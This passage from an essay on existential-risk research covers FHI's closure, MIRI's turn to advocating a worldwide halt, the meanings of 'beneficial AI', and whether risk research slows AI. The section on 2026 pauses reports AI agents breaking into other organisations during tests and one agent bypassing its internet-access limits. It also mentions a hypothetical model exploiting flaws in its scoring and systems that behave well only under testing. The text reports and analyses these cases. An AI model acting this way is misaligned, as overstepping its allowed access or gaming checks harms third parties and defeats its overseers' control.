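FHI had around 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy froze the institute's fundraising and hiring. Researchers left and the institute could not easily replace them. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

Bostrom called FHI's end a "death by bureaucracy", and Sandberg describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy" in the final report. The institute wanted to hire quickly and from any discipline, but the faculty's rules made it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from outside philosophy. The staff invented a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, which was how many it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it.

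The university said much less. In a statement quoted in Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*, it said that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. It recognised the institute's important contribution and expected researchers elsewhere in the university to continue the work. A spokesperson called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the research team, according to *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* in the student newspaper Cherwell. Neither statement gives a specific reason.

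Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, who wrote *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that Oxford had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford did not contradict this, and sent Ough the same general statement when he asked detailed questions.

Many people suspected that the closure had another cause, a 1996 email in which Bostrom claimed that black people were less intelligent than white people and spelled out a racial slur. He published it with an apology in January 2023 because he had learned that a critic was about to release it. Oxford suspended him and investigated. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere, and he returned to work. By Bostrom's account, Oxford also told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The hiring freeze began more than two years before the email became public,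 so the email cannot have started the conflict, though it may have left FHI with fewer defenders.

FHI contributed to its own difficulties. Sandberg admits that the institute put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how its messages would be received. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked there before he helped start CSER, thought that being uncooperative constantly did it serious harm. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and criticised Bostrom in his resignation letter for putting his own research ahead of relations with the university. Ough also heard of smaller irritations, such as a guest's SIM card that FHI forgot to cancel and the faculty kept paying for.

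Most of the detail comes from FHI's side, and Sandberg warns that his history is not unbiased. The head of the faculty declined to comment to Ough. Oxford did not reject the research in its statements. The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre in the same faculty with overlapping interests, outlived FHI, which suggests that the subject alone was not the problem. The closure is therefore weak evidence about the merits of existential-risk research and better evidence about how FHI worked. Its staff had a freedom from plans, hierarchy and academic rewards that helped them take up neglected questions but also made the institute a poor fit for the faculty it depended on.

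### MIRI's changes of direction

Eliezer Yudkowsky was twenty when he founded MIRI in 2000, and he wanted to build a smarter-than-human machine as soon as possible. Such a machine might end disease and poverty, so delay seemed to mean more deaths. In autobiographical essays published in 2008, he recalled assuming that a sufficiently intelligent mind would work out what was right and do it. If that were true, safety would not be a separate problem, and building the machine quickly would be the kindest thing to do.

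He gave up the assumption within a few years. In 2001 the institute published his *Creating Friendly AI*, a long study of how to give a machine benevolent goals, and by about 2003 he had concluded that a careless design would probably be fatal. His reason was essentially the one FHI later formalised as the orthogonality thesis. If intelligence doesn't bring good values, designers have to build them in, and rushing is dangerous. The institute's aim changed from building AI soon to making sure that whoever built it did so safely.

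After it took its present name in 2013, MIRI concentrated on mathematics. In the 2014 research agenda that set out this programme, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein argued that even with unlimited computing power, nobody could write a program that would reliably pursue a useful goal in the real world, because researchers did not yet understand what good reasoning would be for such an agent. Standard theories describe an agent that is separate from its environment and knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, whereas a real machine is part of the world it reasons about, can change its own code, and has limited time to think. MIRI wanted a theory of ideal reasoning that accounted for these differences before anyone built such a machine.

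*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, is probably the best-known result. Ordinary probability theory has no good account of how confident to be in a mathematical claim you haven't had time to prove. Garrabrant and his colleagues treated such probabilities as prices in a market. They wanted a way of setting prices that would prevent any trader using a reasonably fast strategy from making unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. They proved that an algorithm with this property exists and that its probabilities become consistent in the long run, but it is far too slow for practical use. The result answered one of the questions on the agenda, but several others stayed open, and the machine-learning systems that companies were building by then looked little like the agents in the theory.

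In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research that was closer to engineering, and from 2018 it kept most of its results private in case they helped people build dangerous systems. In December 2020 it announced that this work had largely failed. Because MIRI had published so little of it, outsiders could not judge whether the approach was unpromising or the team was too small.

The next change came in January 2024 with the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024). MIRI now expected loss of control over smarter-than-human AI to lead to human extinction. It also saw "a glimmer of hope", because the release of ChatGPT had led policymakers to discuss extinction from AI, and to discuss it better than before. According to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), public communication and policy change became its top priority because it had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment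 in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time.

Duleba (2024) was blunter in *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, writing under the heading "Shut it Down" that MIRI's objective was to convince the major powers to end frontier AI development worldwide before it was too late. In December, MIRI (2024) told supporters that an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments jointly suspended frontier research.

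MIRI's new aim also required changes to its staff. One reader who welcomed the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* wondered whether people hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about alignment could turn to politics. Later that year, in reply to a forum post by Roko, a member of MIRI's communications team said that MIRI had a new technical governance group and a new communications team, and was doing much less alignment research than before. MIRI also did some work in Washington, within US legal limits on lobbying by charities.

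### The case for a halt

MIRI's argument depends on three claims: that smarter-than-human AI built with present methods would escape human control and be deadly, that alignment research would be too slow to prevent this, and that governments can stop the technology, or are at least more likely to succeed than the researchers.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the first claim in their September 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems more than they design them. Training rewards a system for what it does, and nobody can yet tell from its billions of numbers what it is aiming at. They compare training to evolution, which rewarded human ancestors for having descendants but produced people who like sex and use contraception. They expect training to produce machines whose aims differ from their makers' intentions in equally strange ways. They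 add that nobody would get a second attempt with a superhuman machine.

The comparison with evolution shows that rewarding behaviour need not produce the intended motive, but it is less helpful for judging how large the gap would be. Evolution had no foresight and could not inspect its products, whereas engineers can test a system, retrain it and choose not to release it. The authors reply that a sufficiently capable system could behave well under testing, and that tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Present evidence can't settle whether test results will carry over to future machines, and this uncertainty supports serious concern more easily than the near-certainty in the book's title.

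The second claim rests partly on MIRI's own experience. Two decades of work without a solution are some evidence that alignment is hard. But MIRI was a small group and spent much of that time on an unusually abstract approach, so its failures are weaker evidence of what larger teams could achieve by experimenting on working systems. MIRI would reply that developers are moving so fast that those teams have little time to succeed before the machines arrive.

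MIRI is only relatively optimistic about an international agreement. It judged one more achievable than it had once seemed, and more achievable than solving alignment in time, which it considered unlikely. In November 2025 its technical governance team published a detailed proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. Because rival states could not rely on trust, the parties would track specialised AI chips and check how their owners use them. The agreement would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, since better methods could make a dangerous system possible with less computing power. People could keep using existing AI applications.

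The proposal shows that a halt can have checkable rules. Chips are easier to track than ideas, so the ban on research is harder to enforce. It is also more intrusive, much like the surveillance of biologists that worries Martin Rees. The proposal may also have a drawback in MacAskill and Assadi's terms, because a coalition strong enough to police computing worldwide for decades might prevent human extinction but leave humanity with worse institutions.

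### Three organisations compared

The table compares the two organisations with CSER. The column for MIRI covers its work from the 2024 change of strategy to the end of 2025.

| | CSER | FHI (2005–2024) | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Biological, environmental, nuclear, AI and systemic risks, including collapses from which humanity might recover | Existential risks of every kind, along with wider questions about humanity's future | Loss of control over smarter-than-human AI |
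| Share given to AI | About a quarter of publications in 2019–22 | None of its key papers before 2011, 40% from 2015 | Nearly all |
| Audience | Academics, policymakers and industry | Academics at first, later also policymakers, AI developers and general readers | Policymakers and the general public |
| Method | Expert consultation, reviews, modelling and policy advice | Philosophy, mathematics, forecasting and starting new research fields | Public communication and technical work on governance, with some alignment research |
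| Attitude to building advanced AI | Guide it, so as to gain the benefits and avoid catastrophe | Study how to make it safe and how to govern it | Halt it by international agreement until there is a safe way forward |

Despite their differences in the last row, the three agree on several points. Each treats human extinction as a practical problem whose likelihood people can change, and considers advanced AI a possible cause. Their histories also overlap. Yudkowsky spoke at FHI's 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, and Ó hÉigeartaigh ran FHI's administration before becoming CSER's founding executive director. None wants humanity to give up advanced technology permanently. MIRI asks for a halt, but only one that lasts "long enough for the world to find some realistic path forward". Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent halt could itself be an existential catastrophe.

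They disagree mostly about probabilities, which the concept of existential risk leaves open. Another invented calculation with maxipok shows how much these matter. Suppose a campaign has a 1% chance of bringing about a worldwide halt. Someone who thinks that a halt would reduce existential risk from 10% to 8% expects the campaign to lower it by

0.01 × 2 = 0.02 percentage points,

exactly as much as the pandemic monitoring project. Someone who thinks that a halt would reduce it from 95% to 15% expects a fall of

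0.01 × 80 = 0.8 percentage points,

which is forty times as much. On the second view the monitoring project also loses most of its value, since preventing a pandemic does little good if AI kills everyone soon afterwards. A person who holds it has strong reason to work on nothing but AI and to prefer a campaign with poor odds to research with worse ones. MIRI has published no such figures, but "extremely likely" puts it much closer to the second view.

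CSER's founders claimed far less. Price's seat-belt analogy supports studying many dangers and working with the companies that build the technology. FHI's staff thought the most important questions might be ones nobody had asked yet, which is a reason to prefer philosophers to campaigners.

Their institutional settings reinforced these differences. CSER could draw on scientists from across Cambridge, who brought their own subjects with them. FHI belonged to a philosophy faculty, and its most practical large team left to become an independent organisation. MIRI was never part of a university, so it could abandon its research programme and call for an end to frontier AI development without a faculty's permission. But it also had no colleagues from other disciplines to dispute the estimate behind that decision.

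## What "beneficial AI" means and how risk research relates to it

In January 2015, people from CSER, FHI and MIRI signed an open letter in favour of "robust and beneficial" AI. Hardly anyone opposes beneficial AI, but people do not always mean the same thing by it.

### Four meanings

The phrase can refer to:

- AI that avoids disaster, so that it neither causes a catastrophe nor helps anyone to cause one
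- AI that does what people want
- AI that people apply to social problems such as disease and poverty
- AI that brings fairly shared gains

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, uses "beneficial AI" to mean AI that does what people want. In lecture slides on TU Wien's website, he calls machines intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives, and beneficial to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve ours. He illustrates the difference with social-media software that maximises clicks. The software can learn what people like, but it can also change people so that their clicks are easier to predict, and software that is better at maximising clicks does more of this damage.

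Russell's remedy is a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is uncertain what they are. An invented calculation shows why the uncertainty helps. A machine has designed a new drug. It thinks there is a 90% chance that people would want the drug, which would then be worth 10 units to them, and a 10% chance that the drug would be a disaster costing them 200. Releasing it has an expected value of

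0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11,

and doing nothing is worth 0. Asking first is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, because someone will stop the drug if it is a bad one. The machine therefore has a reason to ask, which it would lack if it were certain that people wanted the drug. The argument assumes that whoever answers knows what the drug would do and means well.

An AI system can be beneficial in one of the four senses but not in another. For example, the developers of a hypothetical drug-discovery model train it to predict which molecules are poisonous so that it can discard them. Anyone who reverses one setting, so that the model favors poisonous molecules instead, can use it to search for poisons.

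Releasing the model for anyone to download does not avoid disaster. Restricting it to vetted laboratories would greatly reduce the danger. Deleting it would be safer still, but then it could not help cure anyone, so people must want more from beneficial AI than avoiding disaster.

Russell's definition is harder to apply. A model that gives a poisoner the toxin he asks for is beneficial if "our" objectives are the user's, and harmful if they are humanity's. On the broader reading, somebody has to decide how to weigh one person's wishes against another's. Russell told Noema magazine, in *Human-Compatible AI*, that nobody he knows in alignment research expects to put a single universal set of values into machines. That is a good answer to the fear that engineers will impose their own morality, but the model still needs to refuse the poisoner.

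The model counts as AI for social problems if scientists use it against malaria, whatever else it can do. Whether the gains are fairly shared depends on patents and prices, which have little to do with how the model works. The table describes four versions of the model, each of which fails a different criterion.

| Version of the model | Avoids disaster | Does what its users want | Addresses a social problem | Fairly shared gains |
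|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it, and scientists use it to design cheap malaria drugs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Only vetted laboratories have it. It finds some cheap malaria drugs but often exploits flaws in its scoring to propose useless ones | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Only vetted laboratories have it, and they design cheap wrinkle creams | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Only vetted laboratories have it, and they design malaria drugs that most patients can't afford | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

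Russell separates useful applications of AI from beneficial machines. In a 2020 keynote, he said that AI was already helping to solve global problems, but argued that current methods could not yet make AI good, according to *Is ‘provably beneficial’ AI possible?*, an article from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU.

### The Puerto Rico conference and the open letter

The Future of Life Institute held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. It admitted no journalists and let nobody share a speaker's talk without permission. The institute's own account, *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), credits Jaan Tallinn, the institute and CSER with money and organisational support. Tallinn co-founded both organisations, so it is hard to tell how much of this help came from CSER itself.

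The participants included the founders of the AI company DeepMind, researchers from Google, economists, lawyers, and staff from CSER, FHI and MIRI. They discussed the economy, the law and the prospects for human-level AI. Bostrom, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion might happen, and Yudkowsky was on its panel.

The letter that came out of the conference, Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research to make increasingly capable AI robust and beneficial. Its signatories explained this as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", which is close to Russell's definition. They also called eradicating disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down.

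*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research that the signatories had in mind. Daniel Dewey worked at FHI, and Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute. The paper begins with the economy, including the possibility that automation would widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. It then turns to law and ethics, noting that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 yearly deaths on American roads, manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It also suggests judging policies partly by whether they avoid stifling desirable technology.

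The technical part covers four problems:

- **Verification:** proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets them has no unwanted effects.
- **Security:** keeping out people who would manipulate it.
- **Control:** letting people correct it once it is running.

The distinction between verification and validity matters most for the word "beneficial". A proof about an AI system shows that its behaviour satisfies certain requirements if its environment satisfies certain assumptions. The system can still do harm if an assumption is false or a requirement is badly chosen. Russell and his co-authors give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner tells it to clean up as much dirt as possible instead of asking for a clean floor. It can meet the requirement by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same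 dirt.

Better requirements help, but nobody can prove that they are the right ones, because "beneficial" has no formal definition to check them against. The developers of the drug model could prove that it will never produce a molecule on a list of known poisons, but that proof would not protect against a new poison.

Russell and colleagues also considered future systems that might surpass people at most mental tasks. They thought few researchers would confidently call the chance of building such systems negligible, and compared a modest investment in safety to home insurance. Like Tallinn's seat belt analogy, this comparison supports cheap precautions better than expensive ones.

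On 11 January 2015, CSER reported in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* that over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed the letter. The total later passed 11,000. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leading figures in machine learning, as well as Stephen Hawking and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. All three CSER founders signed, as did Bostrom and four FHI colleagues, and Yudkowsky and four MIRI colleagues.

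Such broad support gave the subject some of the respectability that CSER's founders wanted. It shows that many experts thought the research was worthwhile, but they did not necessarily think a catastrophe was likely. Someone who expected extinction and someone who mainly worried about faulty self-driving cars could both sign.

Musk, already an adviser to CSER, committed $10 million within days. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that the institute chose 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants that July and planned to give them about $7 million. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, had recommended $1,186,000 for the round, and the rest came from Musk.

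The largest grant, $1.5 million or about a fifth of the total, went to a joint research centre run by FHI and CSER. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) gives the amount as £1 million. Oxford said the money would make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI.

MIRI's Benja Fallenstein received a grant to study how to keep superintelligent systems aligned with human values. Other teams planned to work on AI that explains its decisions, the economic effects of AI, human control of weapons, and machines that learn preferences by watching people. None of the projects that Kumar describes used AI to treat a disease or tackle another social problem. In this programme, "beneficial" meant safe, controllable and, to a lesser extent, fairly shared.

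### The Asilomar principles

The Future of Life Institute held a second conference in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where CSER's three founders gave talks or joined panels. The conference produced the 23 *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017). The organisers had asked participants beforehand how people should manage AI, and drew up candidate principles from their answers. A principle was adopted only if 90% of the scientists agreed to it, according to New Atlas' *Move over Asimov*.

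The first principle is that AI research should aim for "beneficial intelligence" instead of "undirected intelligence". Later principles cover three of the four meanings. AI systems should be safe and secure (principle 6), and people should plan for catastrophic or existential risks in proportion to their expected impact (21). The goals of highly autonomous systems should align with human values (10). AI should benefit as many people as possible (14), all of humanity should share the prosperity it creates (15), and superintelligence should serve everyone instead of one state or organisation (23). None of the principles is about directing AI at a particular problem, such as disease.

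The 90% rule favoured statements general enough for almost everyone to accept, so the list gives little guidance when two principles conflict. Releasing the drug model to everyone would serve principle 14 but violate principle 6. Principle 21 ties precautions to expected impact, which is far larger if possible future lives count.

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had signed the 2015 letter, had a different objection to the list. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, Hibbard (2017) argued that its two principles on transparency cover only the causes of harm and the reasons for judicial decisions. He wanted developers to be open about the purpose and means of advanced AI, because many of its actions will be too subtle for people to notice. That seems right for the drug model, since knowing beforehand that it could design a poison is much more useful than explaining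 a poisoning afterwards.

### Why CSER helped to create a second centre

In December 2015 the University of Cambridge announced the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016. The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave £10 million over ten years after inviting proposals for "bold, disruptive thinking". CSER had developed the proposal with a Cambridge humanities centre. The new centre would still stand alone, according to CSER's *Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence* (2015). Price became its first director.

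Its aim was to ensure that people "make the best of the opportunities" of AI over the coming decades, according to a profile by Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, said in the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* that the reason for a separate body was to build on CSER's work on the risks of high-level AI and place those risks "in a broader context", including different kinds of intelligence and the responsible development of technology.

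The Leverhulme Centre took on AI as a whole, including some of its risks, while CSER remained free to study pandemics, climate change and other dangers. The new centre's early projects included work on autonomous weapons and the alignment of AI with human values. FHI and Russell's centre at Berkeley led the alignment project, which looked for ways to stop AI systems from inadvertently acting against human values, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence.

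The arrangement suggests that CSER's founders saw no conflict between studying the risks of AI and wanting its benefits. It also means that CSER's publications alone give an incomplete picture of their views on AI. One drawback is that a centre for risk can recommend a precaution without estimating the benefits that would be lost, and a centre for opportunities can leave catastrophic risks to the other centre. Close cooperation between the two reduces this danger.

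### Part, precondition or rival

Risk research could be part of making AI beneficial, a precondition for it, or in competition with it. Which of these it is depends partly on what "beneficial" means. If beneficial AI is AI that avoids disaster, risk research is part of it by definition. If it is AI that cures malaria, risk research can compete with it for the same programmers.

Russell treats safety as part of building AI. According to Sophos News, he thinks AI students should learn to consider human values the way nuclear fusion researchers regard containment, which means holding an extremely hot gas in place long enough to release energy. People who work on containment aren't opposing fusion, because a reactor doesn't work without it. By the same reasoning, a machine that pursues the wrong goals is badly made, and making it pursue the right ones is ordinary engineering. This view is attractive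 because it makes safety the responsibility of the people who build the systems and know them best.

The comparison is weakest on incentives. When the hot gas in a fusion reactor escapes, it cools and the reaction stops, so no company can sell fusion power without solving containment. An AI company can sell a system it does not fully control, as long as the system usually works. Russell has since compared the race between AI developers to a prisoner's dilemma, according to *Avoiding the Cliff of Uncontrollable AI*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory. Each developer gains by cutting corners whatever the others do, although all of them would be better off if nobody did. Good engineering will not fix that without rules from outside, and it will not stop the poisoner, since the drug model does exactly what he asks.

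CSER's position in 2015 was close to Russell's. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted researchers to ask how to build AI "to provide most benefit", not just whether they could. His agenda included reliable design, job losses, legal responsibility and the rights of people in war. He reported that most experts thought human-level AI was at least decades away, and added that "we need that time". Tallinn compared advanced AI to a rocket, which needs acceleration first and steering once it picks up speed. Both men assumed that safety work could keep up with the technology.

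People who doubt this are more likely to see safety as a precondition. They argue that if people build a dangerous machine too early and it kills everyone, nobody will ever receive the benefits, whereas most of the benefits will still be available if people build a safe one later. The Future of Life Institute itself has moved towards this view. Its *Statement on Superintelligence*, from September 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. More than 134,000 people have signed it.

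Russell accepts a milder version. He told the World Economic Forum that he signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause on more powerful models because governments needed time to catch up on regulation. He can hold both views, since engineers can treat safety as part of their work while governments require it before release.

It is hard to know when developers have met the condition. As Russell and his co-authors explained, nobody can formally prove that a system is beneficial, so demanding proof would in effect be a permanent ban. Scientific consensus is a more realistic test, but a determined minority could withhold it for decades, and delay also does harm. The precondition view is therefore most convincing for machines that could kill everyone and leave no chance to correct the mistake. It is much less convincing for ordinary medical software, whose developers can restrict access, watch for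 problems and repair them.

MIRI takes the strictest position, calling for a worldwide halt. FHI falls between MIRI and CSER. The maxipok rule puts preventing catastrophe ahead of every other benefit, which makes safety a precondition in principle, but in practice FHI worked with AI developers. When it received Musk's money, Bostrom said the aim was to ensure that advances in machine intelligence "will benefit all of society".

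Some critics see the three organisations as rivals to beneficial AI, though none of the organisations sees itself that way. Money and skilled people are limited, and a mathematician who studies superintelligence is not available to design malaria drugs. Precautions can also fall hardest on the people who need the technology most. If only vetted laboratories may use the drug model, a small laboratory in a poor country may fail the vetting, even if people nearby are dying of malaria. The precaution then makes AI safer but less useful, and its benefits are shared less fairly.

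This competition occurs in some cases, but it is not inevitable. Research on machines that explain their decisions could help doctors today and inspectors of much more powerful systems later. Funding for safety also does not always take money from useful applications. Musk paid for the 2015 grants because the letter had persuaded him that leading researchers took safety seriously, and there is no sign that he would otherwise have spent the money on AI for medicine. The charge is strongest against MIRI's proposed halt, under which people could keep the AI applications they already have but would have to wait for more capable systems, including any that might find better drugs.

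## The objection that risk research slows useful technology

Some critics think that warnings about AI catastrophe cost lives, because they hold back a technology that could cure diseases and make people richer. Their argument has four premises:

1. Warnings about catastrophe make people afraid of AI or lead governments to restrict it.
2. The fear or the restrictions delay AI.
3. The delayed AI would have done more good than harm.
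4. The good lost through the delay exceeds the harm that the delay prevents.

The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. Warnings that delay nothing cause no deaths, and a delay that prevents a big enough disaster does more good than harm.

### Who makes the argument

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made this argument years before ChatGPT. For its annual "Luddite Award", given to the year's worst anti-technology idea, ITIF (2015) nominated "alarmists touting an artificial intelligence apocalypse", along with activists against genetically improved food and eight others. ITIF (2016) announced that the alarmists had won with 27% of a public vote, and singled out Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that science-fiction scenarios scare policymakers and the public, which erodes support for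 AI research and adoption. ITIF also feared that panic would discourage investment.

A year earlier, both men had signed the open letter on robust and beneficial AI, whose signatories did not ask anyone to slow down. Atkinson himself struggled to think of anyone who had invested as much in AI as Musk. The award also did not distinguish people who oppose a particular use of technology from people who oppose technology in general. *Spike those “Luddite” Awards*, a blog post from the computing society magazine ACM Ubiquity, makes this point in its subtitle, "Not all innovation is good".

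Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, is more worried about what gloom does to people. In an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, published in Popular Science as *We’re told to fear robots*, he complains that "techno-philanthropists" have paid for institutes dedicated to discovering new existential threats, including FHI and CSER. In another essay adapted from the book, Pinker accepts that the planet faces real threats but thinks that moaning about doom will not make it safer. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Most respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century agreed that the future looked grim and that people should look after themselves and those they love. Torres quotes the passage in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* and objects that the phrase "drumbeat of doom" is misleading.

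The survey shows that pessimism and resignation go together, but it does not show that warnings cause either. Resignation would also be unlikely to delay AI, because people who have given up on the future don't campaign for regulation. Pinker's worry therefore fits poorly with ITIF's. Both effects might occur, but in different people, and a critic who relies on both needs to show which is larger.

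Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who helped develop the first popular web browser, put the argument most strongly. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* of October 2023, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. He thought medicine was in the stone age compared with what people and machines could achieve together, according to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reports that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he was about to appear at Schumer's forum on AI.

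A second article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen made of the lives that AI might end. It is easier to answer yes to the first question now, since MIRI's proposed halt would cover more capable systems of every kind. The second remains unanswered, because Andreessen's manifesto counts the lives AI might save but not those it might end. Nor does it help to call deaths that AI could have prevented murder, since by that standard an investor who funds an advertising company instead of a malaria drug is also a murderer.

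### Whether warnings have delayed AI

ITIF's prediction about investment proved inaccurate. On 11 December 2015, ten days before ITIF published its nominees, Musk, Sam Altman and others announced OpenAI with pledges of $1 billion. They started it partly because they feared what AI might do. Private investment in AI has since grown many times over.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that asked every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed, including Musk and Yoshua Bengio. The letter was about as clear a test of a public warning as anyone could arrange, and AI developers carried on. No major laboratory announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Anthropic released a new model that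 July, the same month Musk announced his own AI company.

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 after their own AI systems breached other organisations. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026). OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted external cyber-security evaluations and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

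In September another OpenAI agent bypassed the limits on its internet access during training. The company paused training and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its assigned scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

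By September 2026, even the heads of AI companies were asking for a slower pace, but the White House refused to impose one. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution* (September 2026).

Risk research may have contributed to the pauses. Safety researchers had spent years telling companies what to test for and when to stop, and a company without such plans might have treated the break-ins as an ordinary security problem. But nobody has measured this influence, and the agents' own actions triggered each pause. The delays have also been short so far, except for the shelved model.

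Fear can delay a useful technology. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up its plan to close its nuclear power stations and burned more coal. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Here too, an accident did more to slow the technology than decades of warnings had. The case shows that critics are right to worry about overreaction, but they have yet to identify a delay in AI that existential-risk researchers caused.

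### The charge that risk research sped AI up

Some people make the opposite complaint, that the researchers who warned about advanced AI helped bring it about. They can point to the origins of three leading AI companies.

Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of DeepMind's founders, spoke in 2010 at the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the institute that became MIRI. They used the conference to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who then backed the company, as Cade Metz recounts in *Genius Makers* (2021). CSER's Jaan Tallinn also invested early. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

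OpenAI was founded partly in response to that purchase, because Musk and Altman did not want one company to control the technology. Both had read and recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, with safety as their stated purpose. Tallinn led its first funding round, which raised $124 million. Each new company was meant to be more careful than the ones before it, but each also increased the competition to develop AI.

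Altman wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. Altman credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind raise money, and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. He may have been teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was also in a position to know.

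It is hard to say how much difference this made. The current boom began in 2012 with an image-recognition program built by three researchers at the University of Toronto. In 2017, Google employees who wanted better machine translation invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models. As chips got cheaper, somebody would have built large models anyway. DeepMind might have found other investors, and Tallinn can argue that careful shareholders are better than careless ones. Still, the evidence that people from the risk field sped AI up includes names, dates and sums of money, and nobody has offered evidence as specific that they slowed it down. Since Andreessen wants AI to develop faster, he should count this in their favour.

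### What a year's delay would cost

Even if warnings have not delayed AI much, they might in future. Whether a delay would be bad depends on how much AI would benefit people and how much safer the delay would make it.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would avert 5% of these deaths, after subtracting any that it causes. Delaying it by a year postpones the whole stream of benefits by a year, which costs

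0.05 × 60 million = 3 million lives.

Some 8.2 billion people are alive. If only they count, the delay breaks even when it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by

3 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.00037,

or 0.037 percentage points. The 5% is invented, and nobody has a good estimate of it, so the table shows what happens with other figures.

| Share of deaths AI would avert | Length of delay | Lives lost | Fall in extinction risk needed to break even |
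|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 0.6 million | 0.007 points |
| 5% | 6 months | 1.5 million | 0.018 points |
| 5% | 1 year | 3 million | 0.037 points |
| 5% | 10 years | 30 million | 0.37 points |
| 25% | 1 year | 15 million | 0.18 points |
| 100% | 1 year | 60 million | 0.73 points |

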